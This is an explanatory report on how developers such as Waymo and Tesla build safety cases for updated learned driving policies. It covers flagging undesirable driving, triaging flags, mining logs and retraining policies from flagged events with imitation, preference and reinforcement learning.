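# Safety cases and the release of updated self-driving software

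## Learned driving policies, software releases and safety cases

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving a vehicle in traffic. The task includes steering, braking, watching the road, reacting to other road users, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defined these terms in its standard J3016, and the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), repeats the definition of an ADS in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020).

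J3016 also sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a person drives and the car helps with steering, speed or both. At Level 3, the system drives, but the person must take over when prompted, according to Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide. A Level 4 system does all the driving within the conditions it was designed for, and handles failures without needing a person to take over. A robotaxi that crosses Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat operates at Level 4. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs such a service in US cities. It has published more than any other operator about how it judges its software, so most of the public evidence is Waymo's account of its own work.

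### Why a fix usually means retraining

The driving policy is the part of an ADS that determines how the car should move. Engineers can write one by hand as a long set of conditions, such as slowing to a given speed if a pedestrian stands within a given distance of the crossing. When the car slows too late, an engineer finds the condition, changes the number and searches the code for whatever else depends on it. Such edits can also go wrong, but engineers can read the dependencies in the code.

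A learned driving policy is a trained model that turns what the vehicle senses into a planned path. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical parameters, which training adjusts until the output resembles the examples of good driving. The same parameters affect decisions at a crossing, at a freeway merge and beside a parked van, so no single line of code controls how the car treats crossings. To change that behaviour, the developer usually has to retrain the model with better examples, which also changes parameters that other decisions depend on.

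Training a policy on one situation can change its behaviour in others. Let f(x) be one output of the policy, such as the speed it chooses in situation x. One training step on a corrected example a changes the parameters by −η∇L(a), where L(a) measures how far the policy is from the desired behaviour in a, η is the step size and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The speed chosen in another situation b then shifts by roughly −η∇f(b)·∇L(a). This product is zero only if one of the gradients is zero or the two are at right angles, and there is no general reason to expect either in a model that shares its parameters across situations. Developers can limit the shift by mixing the corrections with many older examples, but they can't tell from the code that it is harmless. For example, a car trained to slow earlier beside parked vans, because cyclists come out from behind them, might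 also crawl down every street where couriers are unloading. Someone has to test the new policy in simulation or on the road to find out.

There are possible remedies besides retraining. Waymo's December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described a separate onboard layer that checks the trajectories its learned model proposes. A developer could in principle tighten such a check. An operator can also keep its cars off a troublesome road.

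### The improvement loop

In the same post, Waymo described how it uses instances of poor driving to develop a new release. A learned evaluation system called the Critic flags poor behaviour on fully driverless trips. Waymo then generates better alternatives and uses them as training data. The improved policy goes into the company's simulator, where the Critic checks whether the fix worked. Finally, Waymo applies its safety framework, a set of methods, targets and decision procedures for judging a release. The new version goes out to the fleet only after the framework has confirmed an "absence of unreasonable risk", a term explained below.

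A second, inner loop runs entirely in simulation. It trains the policy by reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward.

Waymo first trains a model that is too large for the computer in the car. It then distils this model, which means training a smaller one to reproduce what the large one does, and the smaller model drives the car. A correction that works in the large model may not carry over to the smaller one, so the tests that matter for release are tests of the smaller model.

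This description is Waymo's own, and it is general. Waymo gives no figures for how many flagged events lead to a change, how often a correction fails in simulation or how long one pass through the loop takes. It does say that the driving policy, the simulator and the Critic all derive from a single underlying model, the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo presents this as a strength, but it is also a reason for some caution, because the Critic may share the weaknesses of the driving policy it evaluates. If the foundation model represents some kind of roadside object badly, the car could mishandle it and the Critic could fail to flag the error. Waymo does not discuss this possibility in the post.

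### What a developer puts forward, and what counts as safe

A release candidate is a specific version of the software, on a specific vehicle and for a specific use, that a developer puts forward for deployment. This definition follows *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo staff on how the company approves releases. A version that carries passengers in one model of car becomes a new candidate when the company moves it to another model, even if the code stays the same. More often, the software changes and the cars stay the same. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how engineers in one of the company's test programmes check such changes by running each candidate through a set of simulated conflicts, some new and some carried over from earlier releases.

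The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions the developer designed the system to drive in, such as road types, speeds, weather and places. One system's ODD might be traffic jams on freeways, and another's a single neighbourhood in good weather. An update can widen the ODD as well as correct a fault. Favarò and colleagues give the example of driving in denser fog, a new capability that the company can include or leave out when it approves a release. They also point out that the same ODD can carry different risks in two cities if one gets more of the heavy rain that the ODD allows.

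The international standard ISO 26262 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all mitigations are in place. For example, a car that slows beside parked vans may still hit a child who runs out two metres ahead of it. Better engineering reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), an academic account of these concepts, a system in open traffic carries some risk even when it behaves exactly as specified.

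Since some risk always remains, the field defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning that people judge the remaining risk acceptable. ISO 26262 ties this judgement to "valid societal moral concepts", so it is partly moral and test data alone cannot settle it. A fleet that crashed far less often than human drivers might still pose an unreasonable risk if its cars drove past stopped school buses. Regulators have mostly used human driving as the baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that baseline in both the EU's 2022 regulation and UN Regulation 157. The global rules that a UN vehicle-standards forum adopted in June 2026 require performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). To apply the judgement to a particular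 candidate release, a developer sets acceptance criteria, which are conditions on performance or process. Waymo has published twelve such criteria, but not their numerical targets.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For a robotaxi in Phoenix, a developer might use collision tests, crash records and analyses of possible faults to argue that the car is safe enough to carry passengers there without a driver. Safety cases are older than self-driving cars, and several industries adopted them after disasters, as Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues recount in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). Among developers of automated driving, Aurora has published the structure of its safety case, and Gatik has published a framework for assessing its own. The UN rules of 2026 are also based on safety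 cases, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Waymo uses a readiness review to assess one release candidate against its safety framework. Its safety case is a broader argument that the framework itself, if applied consistently and rigorously, will lead to acceptably safe releases, both the first and later ones. The argument for an update therefore relies heavily on a procedure that Waymo has already defended in general terms, and the review has to supply whatever is specific to that version. In its post *Safe to Deploy*, Waymo states that it applies the same analysis to "safety-relevant software updates" as it did to the original driverless service. The post does not explain which updates count as safety-relevant.

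### Prediction and observation, verification and validation

Before deployment, everything a developer claims about a candidate release's safety on the road is a prediction based on simulation, closed-course tests and test drives on public roads. After deployment, observations such as crashes per million miles can confirm or contradict that prediction. Favarò and colleagues complain that people often confuse the two. A good crash record describes versions that have already driven, while a candidate has no driverless record of its own at the time of the release decision.

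Serious crashes are rare, and Favarò and colleagues accepted in their 2023 paper that it would take a number of years to gain high confidence from outcome measures. A fleet that receives regular updates may well retire a software version long before that version has driven enough miles to establish how safe it was. The observed record then covers a succession of versions, and using it as evidence about the next one requires an argument that it still applies.

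Verification means checking whether the system meets its stated requirements, while validation means checking whether it is safe in use, including whether the requirements were the right ones. If a requirement reads "stop at least two metres short of a crossing when someone is on it", engineers can measure whether the candidate meets it. But the car could stop correctly at every crossing and still brake so sharply that the driver behind runs into it. If no requirement covers the driver behind, verification can't expose the problem, because it takes the list of requirements as given.

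A developer can rerun the same requirement tests on every candidate release, but validating an update in real traffic requires more driving. At Waymo, part of this validation continues after release, through monitoring of the cars in service, so the company decides to release an update before validation is complete.

### What a case for release must show

The developer of an update has to determine what must be shown about the new version that was not already shown about the old one. Proving everything again would mean discarding the road record with each release, and the developer could hardly ever update its fleet. But showing only that a fault is gone assumes that the fix changed no other behavior, which a learned policy does not guarantee. Even showing that the fault is gone is not easy. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether a Waymo software fix had stopped the cars from passing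 school buses with flashing lights, because most of the violations came after the company had reported the fix complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

A case for release needs at least six premises.

1. The developer found the fault. An error that nobody notices never enters the loop, and an error that someone describes wrongly will probably get the wrong correction.

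2. The training corrects it. The improvement has to reach situations of the same kind, since a car that has learned to handle one recorded intersection may repeat the mistake at the next.

3. Nothing else broke. An average can hide this. If the new version does slightly better in a thousand scenarios and newly fails in ten, the total may rise while ten groups of road users are worse off than before.

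4. The tests predict the road. Most tests of a new version take place in simulation, and Waymo itself maintains that neither simulation nor driving with a test driver can replicate the range of situations its cars meet when fully in charge. The company was praising its road data when it wrote that, but the remark applies equally to its tests.

5. Old evidence still applies. Waymo's readiness reviews combine tests of the candidate with road data from earlier versions that the company considers still relevant to how the new one behaves. By December 2025 its cars had driven well over 100 million driverless miles. How many of those miles count towards a policy that did not drive them is a matter for argument.

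6. The operator will catch the remaining errors in time. Waymo rolls releases out in phases, caps the mileage, watches the cars and can suspend the service. Suppose an error occurs once in ten million miles and the fleet drives two million miles a week. It will then appear about once every five weeks. If the operator first gives the update to a tenth of the fleet, the wait grows to about fifty weeks, so a cautious first phase limits the harm from a common error and will probably miss a rare one altogether.

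These three premises can fail together, because the evidence that the training worked and that nothing else broke comes largely from simulation. If the simulator misrepresents how cyclists react to the car, all three could be false even though every test result looks normal. Engineers can partly check the simulator by comparing its predictions for an earlier version with what that version did on the road. But this tests the simulator only in situations the old policy reached, and the new policy may bring the car into others.

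## How undesirable driving is found and flagged

A case for release rests on the premise that the developer found the fault, which in a large fleet depends on flags. A flag is a mark, possibly mistaken, that a program or a person puts on a stretch of recorded driving that may deserve attention.

Flags are easy to confuse with hazards, incidents and defects. Suppose an ADS cannot reliably detect a thin chain across the entrance to a car park. That weakness is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, from the day the software is released, even if no car ever encounters such a chain. If a car drives into one, that is an incident, whether or not anyone notices. A flag is a mark that someone or something adds to the recording. If the manufacturer or NHTSA concludes that the weakness poses an unreasonable risk to safety, it is a safety defect under US law, and the manufacturer must recall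 the vehicles. Very few flags lead to a recall, and many mark driving that was fine, such as a hard stop for a dog.

### How the Critic judges driving

Waymo's Critic automatically flags undesirable driving. Waymo builds it in the same way as the driving policy, by distilling a large "teacher" model, which judges driving, into smaller "student" models, which scan the logs. This saves computing, but because a student learns only from the teacher's judgements, it will probably miss any kind of driving mistake that the teacher misses. It may also lose distinctions that the teacher rarely makes, because rare cases contribute little to the average error that training reduces.

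A program that reviews a driving log can use later frames to interpret earlier ones. An object that is blurred at sixty metres, for example, may be clear at ten. The Critic could therefore catch mistakes that the car's own software could not have detected at the time, although Waymo does not explain how much the Critic uses later frames.

The Critic checks for unsafe driving, breaches of traffic law, and lesser faults such as jerky turns or uncomfortable braking, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. These criteria can conflict. Braking hard to avoid a child is uncomfortable but safe, so the Critic may flag the right decision for discomfort. Waymo does not explain how the Critic weighs the criteria against each other.

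Waymo says that the Critic examines the millions of miles its cars drive each week, and tens of billions more in simulation, freeing its engineers to work on the most complex cases. It also says that without a good Critic, the driving system risks "grading its own homework". The separation is only partial, however, because the Critic and the driving system share a foundation model. NVIDIA's driving model for developers, Alpamayo 2 Super, can also serve as a critic, as well as a teacher for driving policies and a tool for producing training data, so developers don't need a separate model for each job.

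### Flags from riders, remote staff and outsiders

Waymo also uses feedback from riders and communities. A rider might report that the car dropped her on the wrong side of a busy road, even though an automatic detector would classify the trip as safe and smooth. But rider feedback misses some problems, because many riders look at their phones and a car on its way to a pickup is empty.

Requests for remote assistance are another source of flags. Robotaxi companies employ staff whom a car can contact when its software can't determine what to do, for instance when a police officer is waving traffic through a red light. Each request marks a situation the software could not handle alone. Requests don't capture confident mistakes, because a car that misreads the officer's gesture and drives on doesn't send one. Staff who monitor the fleet after a release also flag collisions and other events in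 service.

People outside the company can report undesirable driving that the developer may not be looking for. Police officers stop cars, and a school district with cameras on its buses can send video of every car that passed a bus while its lights were flashing. These reports are few and may arrive weeks late, but they are valuable because they do not depend on the developer's models.

### Triggers on Tesla's cars

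Tesla's customers generate more driving data than the company could store, so it has to choose what to keep. Its head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), named three methods in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*: explicit triggers, small neural networks that look for particular scenarios, and a constant comparison between what the model predicted and what then happened. The comparison resembles what the industry calls shadow mode, in which a person drives while the software works out what it would do, and data from moments when the two differ is flagged to be kept.

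*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a European patent that Tesla holds, describes how the small networks could work. If the driving software handles tunnel exits badly, engineers collect perhaps a hundred or a thousand examples and train a small classifier on them. The classifier takes as input the intermediate output of the neural network that already runs in the car, so it needs little extra computing. Engineers can send it to the fleet without changing the core driving software. In each car, it scores the sensor data, and the car uploads any data that scores above a threshold. Filters can limit uploads further, for example to one every half hour or to moments soon after an automated driving feature disengaged. The patent does not prove that Tesla uses this method today.

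With triggers of this kind, someone has to think of tunnel exits before the fleet will collect footage of them, and footage that scores too low may never reach the company. Waymo's Critic runs on logs after the drive, so engineers can improve it and rerun it on any logs they have kept. Tesla's advantage is that a driver can take over from the system, and each takeover serves as a rough flag that driverless cars don't produce.

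### Forty bad events in four million miles

Because truly bad driving is rare, most flags are false even when the detector is good. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and has one truly bad event every 100,000 miles, or 40 a week. A detector that catches 90% of them and raises one false flag per 1,000 miles would produce 36 true flags and 4,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be true. These figures are invented, since Waymo's accounts of the Critic include neither a detection rate nor a false-flag rate.

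If bad events occur b times per mile, and the detector catches a share d of them and raises f false flags per mile, the share of flags that are true is db/(db + f). In the example, db is 0.000009 and f is 0.001, so the share is low mainly because of false flags. Catching every bad event would raise it only from 0.89% to 0.99%. To make half the flags true, the developer would have to cut false flags to about one per 111,000 miles.

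People could still review all 4,036 flags. At three minutes each, this would take about 200 hours a week, or five full-time reviewers, which a large company can afford. But each reviewer would watch about 160 clips a day and find one or two real events, and people who see almost nothing but false alarms tend to become careless. People could not review every flag from simulation, because ten billion simulated miles at the same rate would produce ten million false flags.

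So the developer needs a way to triage the flags before people review them. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) listed identifying the most valuable data among the key challenges of the company's machine-learning systems. Suppose a second model ranks the 4,036 flags and places 90% of the true ones in the top 5%. Reviewers then watch about 200 clips and find about 32 real events, roughly one in six. They miss about four other real events that were flagged, in addition to the four that the detector missed.

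The order of the clips depends on what the ranking measures. If it measures only the detector's confidence, a clip that almost certainly shows harsh braking on an empty street will rank above one with a 5% chance of showing a near miss with a pedestrian. Ranking by severity as well would reverse them. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving, uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to score the severity of 30-second clips from 1 to 10, where 1 or 2 means routine driving, 7 or 8 a safety-critical interaction, and 9 or 10 an extremely rare event such as an imminent collision. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) instead ranks scenes by rarity, giving a high score to any element that few scene descriptions mention, followed by a manual check. Rarity is a poor measure of danger, because a horse in a field beside the road may be rarer than a car that cuts across a cyclist's path.

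Priorities can also apply before the data leave the car. *US 12,394,262 B2* (USPTO, 2025), a patent on data collection by self-driving vehicles, covers a system in which a trigger with a high enough priority makes the vehicle stop driving to process the data.

A strict severity ranking also means that nobody looks at the flags at the bottom of the list. Fifty mild flags for late braking at one kind of junction may point to a weakness that will be dangerous when a child is crossing. Developers can guard against this by grouping similar flags and sending reviewers a random sample from the lower ranks.

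*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for one search of this kind at Waymo, which looked for unusual situations, such as debris on the road or vehicles cutting in, in 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. Hand-written rules and AI models reduced these to 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of what remained. That yield is far higher than 1%, but the search looked for challenging situations, whether or not the car drove badly in them, and those are presumably much more common than bad driving. Xu and colleagues put the frequency of such situations at under 0.03%, but the true frequency could be higher because the reviewers saw only what the rules and models had selected.

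Finding what a detector misses is harder than counting its false flags. In the worked example, the four missed events are somewhere in nearly 4 million unflagged miles, so a reviewer who watched 10,000 of those miles at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing one. Reports from outsiders can help estimate how much the detector misses. If outsiders report 20 real events and the detector had already flagged 12 of them, it probably catches around 60% of events of that type. This estimate is rough because it uses only 20 reports, and it applies only to the kinds of event that outsiders notice.

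### Driving that looks fine

Some errors do not show up in the car's motion. For example, a car might pass a stopped school bus at a steady speed, with plenty of room and no child in the road. A trigger for harsh manoeuvres would not fire, and the rider might have no complaint. To flag the error, a detector has to recognise the bus, register that its lights are flashing and apply the state's rule on which lanes must stop. If any of these steps fails, the trip looks like good driving. A car might also mistake a traffic officer for an ordinary pedestrian, wait until he stands still and pull away gently, even though he had signalled it to stay.

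Comparison with human drivers can miss undesirable driving that is common among them. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) describes the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left quickly before the oncoming traffic sets off. The turn is common in Pittsburgh but technically illegal. A detector that learned normal driving from local drivers could rate it as normal. Comparing the model's prediction with a human driver's choice would also fail to flag it wherever people routinely break the rule.

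The scoring instructions for *nuReasoning* can filter out such cases. A clip counts as valuable only if the unusual element clearly changed the car's behaviour, for example by making it brake, yield or steer away. This is a sensible way to collect examples of difficult reactions, but it can miss clips where the error was a failure to react. A clip of a car driving straight past a flashing school bus would probably score 3 or 4, the band for noteworthy conditions that made no difference to the driving.

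Checking directly whether the car followed the rule works better. A program can list every encounter with a stopped school bus and record whether the car stopped, however smooth the ride was. But someone has to think of the rule first, and an outside report may prompt them to.

### Searching the logs for more of the same

Once a report reveals an error of this kind, the developer needs to know how often it has already happened. Searching petabytes of logs by hand would take too long and cost too much, as *SMc2f* (2026) points out. Researchers have therefore worked on scenario mining, in which an engineer describes a situation in words and software finds recordings of it.

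Davidson and colleagues tested how well methods find driving scenarios described in text, using 1,000 recorded drives, each 15 to 20 seconds long, and 10,000 text queries. One of their measures was balanced accuracy, which averages how often a method flags recordings that contain the scenario and how often it leaves the others unflagged. Random guessing would score 50%. Methods that matched images to the text with existing vision-language models scored about 50 to 55%. The best baseline used a language model to turn each query into a short program, built from simple functions such as "turning" or "changing lanes", and ran the program on the recorded tracks of nearby road users. It scored 71.8% with tracks from perception software and 81.1% with tracks that people had annotated. Better perception would therefore close only part of the gap to 100%, and much of the rest comes from programs that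 do not capture what the query meant.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* that the six leading entries in a 2026 competition on the same recordings scored between 73% and 81%. On the main measure, which requires identifying the right road user at the right moment, the winner scored 38.5 out of 100. Entries in 2025 scored above 50 on a measure of the same name, but the two years' scores are probably not comparable, since Cao and colleagues' own basic version scored only 22 despite using a newer language model.

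Mistakes in the programs that language models write to search driving logs can mislead engineers working on safety. Davidson and colleagues found that a model asked for bicycles in front of a car might write code that looks for a car in front of bicycles. Cao and colleagues found that some programs set conditions so strict that the search returned nothing. An engineer who gets an empty result may conclude that the fault was a one-off. To reduce such errors, Cao and colleagues ran each program on real logs, summarised what it had retrieved and had the language model repair the code. In their validation tests, this raised balanced accuracy from 77% to 80%.

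Even 80% accuracy is far too low for searching a fleet's clips, because the errors being searched for are rare. Suppose 100 clips in a million show a car passing a school bus illegally, and a search tool is right 80% of the time both on those clips and on the others. It finds 80 of the 100 but also returns about 200,000 clips that don't show the error. Developers can use tools like this to narrow a search, but not yet to measure how often an error occurred.

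### Near misses, and what a count can show

Developers pay attention to near misses and rule violations partly because crashes are too rare to learn from quickly. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and has one serious crash per 10 million miles, or 0.4 a week on average. If an update doubled that rate, it would take about ten weeks for the expected total to reach two standard deviations above normal, with eight crashes instead of four. If the fleet has one near miss per 100,000 miles, it averages 40 a week with a standard deviation of about six, so a doubling to 80 would be clear in the first week.

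This works only if near misses and crashes have the same causes. That is plausible for close passes of pedestrians. Elluswamy showed one as a failure in his talk, in which a car had driven perhaps too close to a person on foot, and Tesla replayed the scene with a newer network to see whether it would keep more distance. Shared causes are less plausible for crashes in which another driver hits a stationary robotaxi. Violations also matter in themselves, since illegally passing a school bus is unacceptable even if no child is near.

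The number of flags, however, does not measure risk. If Waymo halved the Critic's false-flag rate in the worked example, the weekly total would fall from 4,036 to 2,036 even if the cars drove the same way. The total would also rise if the Critic became more sensitive, or fall if the cars moved to quieter streets. Nor does the count reflect severity, so a hundred jerky turns add more to it than one near miss with a child.

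Counts of physical events, such as emergency braking, avoid only some of these problems. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety data, supports the company's request for European approval of its supervised Level 2 system. In North America, Tesla reports 74–84% fewer automatic emergency braking activations with the system than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. The reduction in major collisions was smaller, at 40–69%, so a fall in braking events does not imply an equal fall in crashes. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and if they do so mostly where driving is easy, part of both reductions comes from the choice of road.

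## How a flagged event becomes training data

Suppose a robotaxi is following a cyclist along a street with one lane each way. The cyclist moves out to go round a delivery van stopped half in the lane, and an oncoming car leaves the robotaxi too little room to pass her at a safe distance. The robotaxi should stay behind her for a few seconds, but it passes her at 15 mph, leaving 60 centimetres between its side and her handlebars. She wobbles but stays upright, and the Critic flags the event.

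The developer can't simply add this recording to the training data, because a policy that learned to copy the mistake in it would become more likely to squeeze past the next cyclist. Waymo used to rely heavily on manual driving for training, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage, so more and more of its data shows the car's own decisions, good and bad.

### From the log to a scene the car can drive again

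The developer first extracts the right stretch of the log. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes work with cars in three Chinese cities whose drivers supervise the system and take over when necessary. At each takeover, the car saves data from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after, including the sensor recordings, the model's plans and the driver's actions. A driverless car has no takeovers, so the developer would centre the extract on the flagged moment.

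The seconds before that moment matter most. Three seconds before the close pass, the robotaxi, travelling at 15 mph, was about 20 metres away and could still have made the good decision to drop back behind the cyclist. Once it was beside her, even braking might have left it stuck there. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a training system that uses a learned model to generate what a car's cameras would show. The system starts each simulation from a recording of the moments before the target event, to give the policy time to respond.

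Waymo then uses "auto-labelers" to categorise the data, though it does not list the categories. For the van and the cyclist, useful labels would include the path of each road user and the cause of the mistake. Perhaps the car detected the cyclist late, or wrongly predicted that she would stop behind the van, or predicted her path correctly but accepted a gap of 60 centimetres. Each cause needs a different correction. If the car never detected her, training the policy to leave more room for cyclists won't help.

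Some flagged events require no correction to the policy. *DRARL* (2025) looked for the cause of each disengagement of a robotaxi's automated driving. If it found one, it trained the policy on imagined scenes with the same cause. If it found none, it left the policy unchanged.

To work out what the car should have done, the developer also needs a simulation of the scene in which the car can act differently. The simplest kind is a map with moving boxes for the van, the cyclist and the oncoming car. A more elaborate kind recreates the camera images, so that the policy receives the view from the car's new position. Ren and colleagues used the second kind for testing, but the other road users in their scenes repeated their recorded movements. In a simulation like that, even if the robotaxi waits, the cyclist still rides as she did with a car close beside her.

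### Finding a better action

People are the most direct source of a better action. A test driver could drive the reconstructed scene, or the developer could search for recordings of drivers who waited behind a cyclist. In a supervised car, the driver's takeover also provides a correction, but it often comes late. If a driver had taken over beside the cyclist, the log would contain three seconds of bad driving and then a sharp brake, and a policy that copied it would learn to brake sharply beside cyclists. Drivers also sometimes take over when the car's plan was fine.

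Ren and colleagues tried to allow for both problems. They shifted each human correction earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. To these candidate paths they added the 32 paths the deployed model had considered and random variations of them. A second model, which had learned from expert driving and the takeover logs, then scored all the candidates. The best candidate replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if it beat the recording by a set margin. This changed about a third of the training targets in those six seconds. When the researchers removed both limits, they replaced 78% of the targets and got a slightly worse policy.

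The training data came from 11,162 takeovers, and the test used 587 scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The deployed model passed 70.9% of them, meaning it produced a valid path and hit nothing. Training it to copy the recorded driving, including the late corrections, raised the pass rate to 75.3%, and training it on the improved targets raised it to 81.6%. The test scenes most similar to the case of the van and the cyclist were those where the car had to go around an obstacle with oncoming traffic. In these, copying the recordings lowered the pass rate from 40.8% to 38.8%, while the improved targets raised it to 51.0%. The percentages imply about 49 such scenes, so copying led to one more failure than the deployed model had, and the improved targets led to five fewer, which still left about 24 failures.

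If there is no human correction, a developer can run a planner, a program that searches for a good path through the reconstructed scene. For example, it might generate several hundred paths, discard any that come within 1.5 metres of the cyclist or meet the oncoming car, and choose the smoothest of the rest. This works on driverless logs, and Waymo may produce its alternative behaviours this way, although it does not describe its method. The weakness is that someone has to decide in advance what makes a path good. When Ren and colleagues improved the same takeover recordings with an optimiser that scored paths by fixed rules, the pass rate rose by only one percentage point, to 71.9%.

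A planner can also use information that the car did not have. The recording includes the next ten seconds, in which the cyclist moves out. If the planner makes the car brake before she shows any sign of doing so, the policy gets an example of braking for no visible reason and may learn to brake beside vans at random.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into a version of this problem in *Learning from Mistakes*. A camera-based policy drove in a simulator, and a rule-based program with complete information about the simulated world took over whenever the policy was about to collide, failed to slow behind another car or got stuck. Over three rounds of collecting takeovers and retraining, the policy's driving score rose from 84.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but three of those five points came in the first round. The researchers suspect that the later gains were small because the program had information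 that the policy's single front camera could not capture.

The recorded mistake becomes useful once the developer has something better to compare it with. In preference optimisation, training raises the probability of the better action relative to the worse one. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of ways to refine driving policies after their first training, give the usual loss as

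−log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]).

Here w is the better action (waiting), l is the worse one (squeezing past), π is the probability under the new policy and π₀ is the probability under the old one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the new policy shifts probability from squeezing past to waiting. *TakeAD* (2025) describes a system that first copies expert takeovers and then applies this kind of training to them.

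### Imitation and compounding error

Once the developer has a better action for each moment of the scene, the policy can learn to imitate it. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s. With N examples, the imitation loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ).

The loss is small when the policy gives a high probability to the action in each example. But the loss covers only the situations in the examples. Suppose the new target keeps the robotaxi five metres behind the cyclist, but the retrained policy instead ends up two metres behind her and slightly to the left. No example shows what to do from there, and the most similar ones in the training data may be of cars overtaking.

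Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations the expert would have reached. Its first error may take it somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong. In a drive of T steps, the first error comes at step t with probability at most ε, and up to T − t + 1 steps go wrong, including that one. The expected number of bad steps is therefore at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2. Ross and Bagnell's bound, εT², is also quadratic in T. With ten decisions a second and an error rate of one in a thousand, up to about 5 of the 100 steps in a ten-second drive go wrong on average. Doubling the drive to twenty seconds raises that limit to about 20 of 200 steps, four times as many.

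A policy that could always recover within five steps would have, on average, at most half a bad step in ten seconds and one in twenty seconds. Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger in 2011 to teach recovery. The policy drives, an expert states what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the developer adds these answers to the training data and retrains the policy. The training data then includes situations such as being two metres behind the cyclist and slightly to the left. It is hard to find an expert who can answer for every moment of every drive.

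Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) used a trained model as the expert in *OPTED*. They trained a "teacher" by reinforcement learning in a simple simulator that contained only maps and boxes. They then let a camera-based policy drive through reconstructed real scenes, placed the teacher in each situation the policy reached, and trained the policy on what the teacher did next. They scored each policy on its progress along the route, with zero for any scene in which the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the recorded path. One policy's score rose from 26.5% to 41.8%, and another's from 3.9% to 37.1%.

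The researchers also trained both policies on the recorded human driving from the same scenes. The first policy then planned paths much closer to the human ones, with an average error of 0.6 metres instead of 4.3, but it drove worse in the simulator, where its driving score fell from 26.5% to 12.8%. The second policy's score rose to 25.2%, partly because it had adapted to the simulator's images.

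Comma.ai already uses policies trained this way in its driver-assistance products. The company's paper *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes a policy that learned from its own driving in a simulator built on real human driving. The published work concerns steering.

### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning can do without a target path. The policy drives the van scene many times, and a reward function scores each attempt. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

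J = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)],

where r is the reward at step t and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because the policy experiences the results of its own actions, it can learn to recover from errors. It may also find a solution that nobody demonstrated, such as easing off early enough that it never has to brake hard behind the cyclist.

Waymo tested a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), which trained policies to maximise J + λE[log π(a | s)]. The second term rewards agreement with human drivers, and λ sets its weight. The reward in J penalised only leaving or nearly leaving the road and coming within a metre of another vehicle, so the policy had to learn the rest of driving by imitation. The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, and a classifier ranked ten-second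 segments by how likely an existing planner was to have a collision or near miss in them. The table gives results for policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road, and progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
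| Imitation of recorded actions | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation while driving in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Combined | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined policy failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitation methods. Across all scenes, it was no safer than that method and covered less ground. The failure counts are also somewhat unreliable because the other road users replayed their recorded movements. The researchers examined 40 failures of the combined policy and found that 15 were collisions in which a replayed road user ran into the car after the car had departed from the recording.

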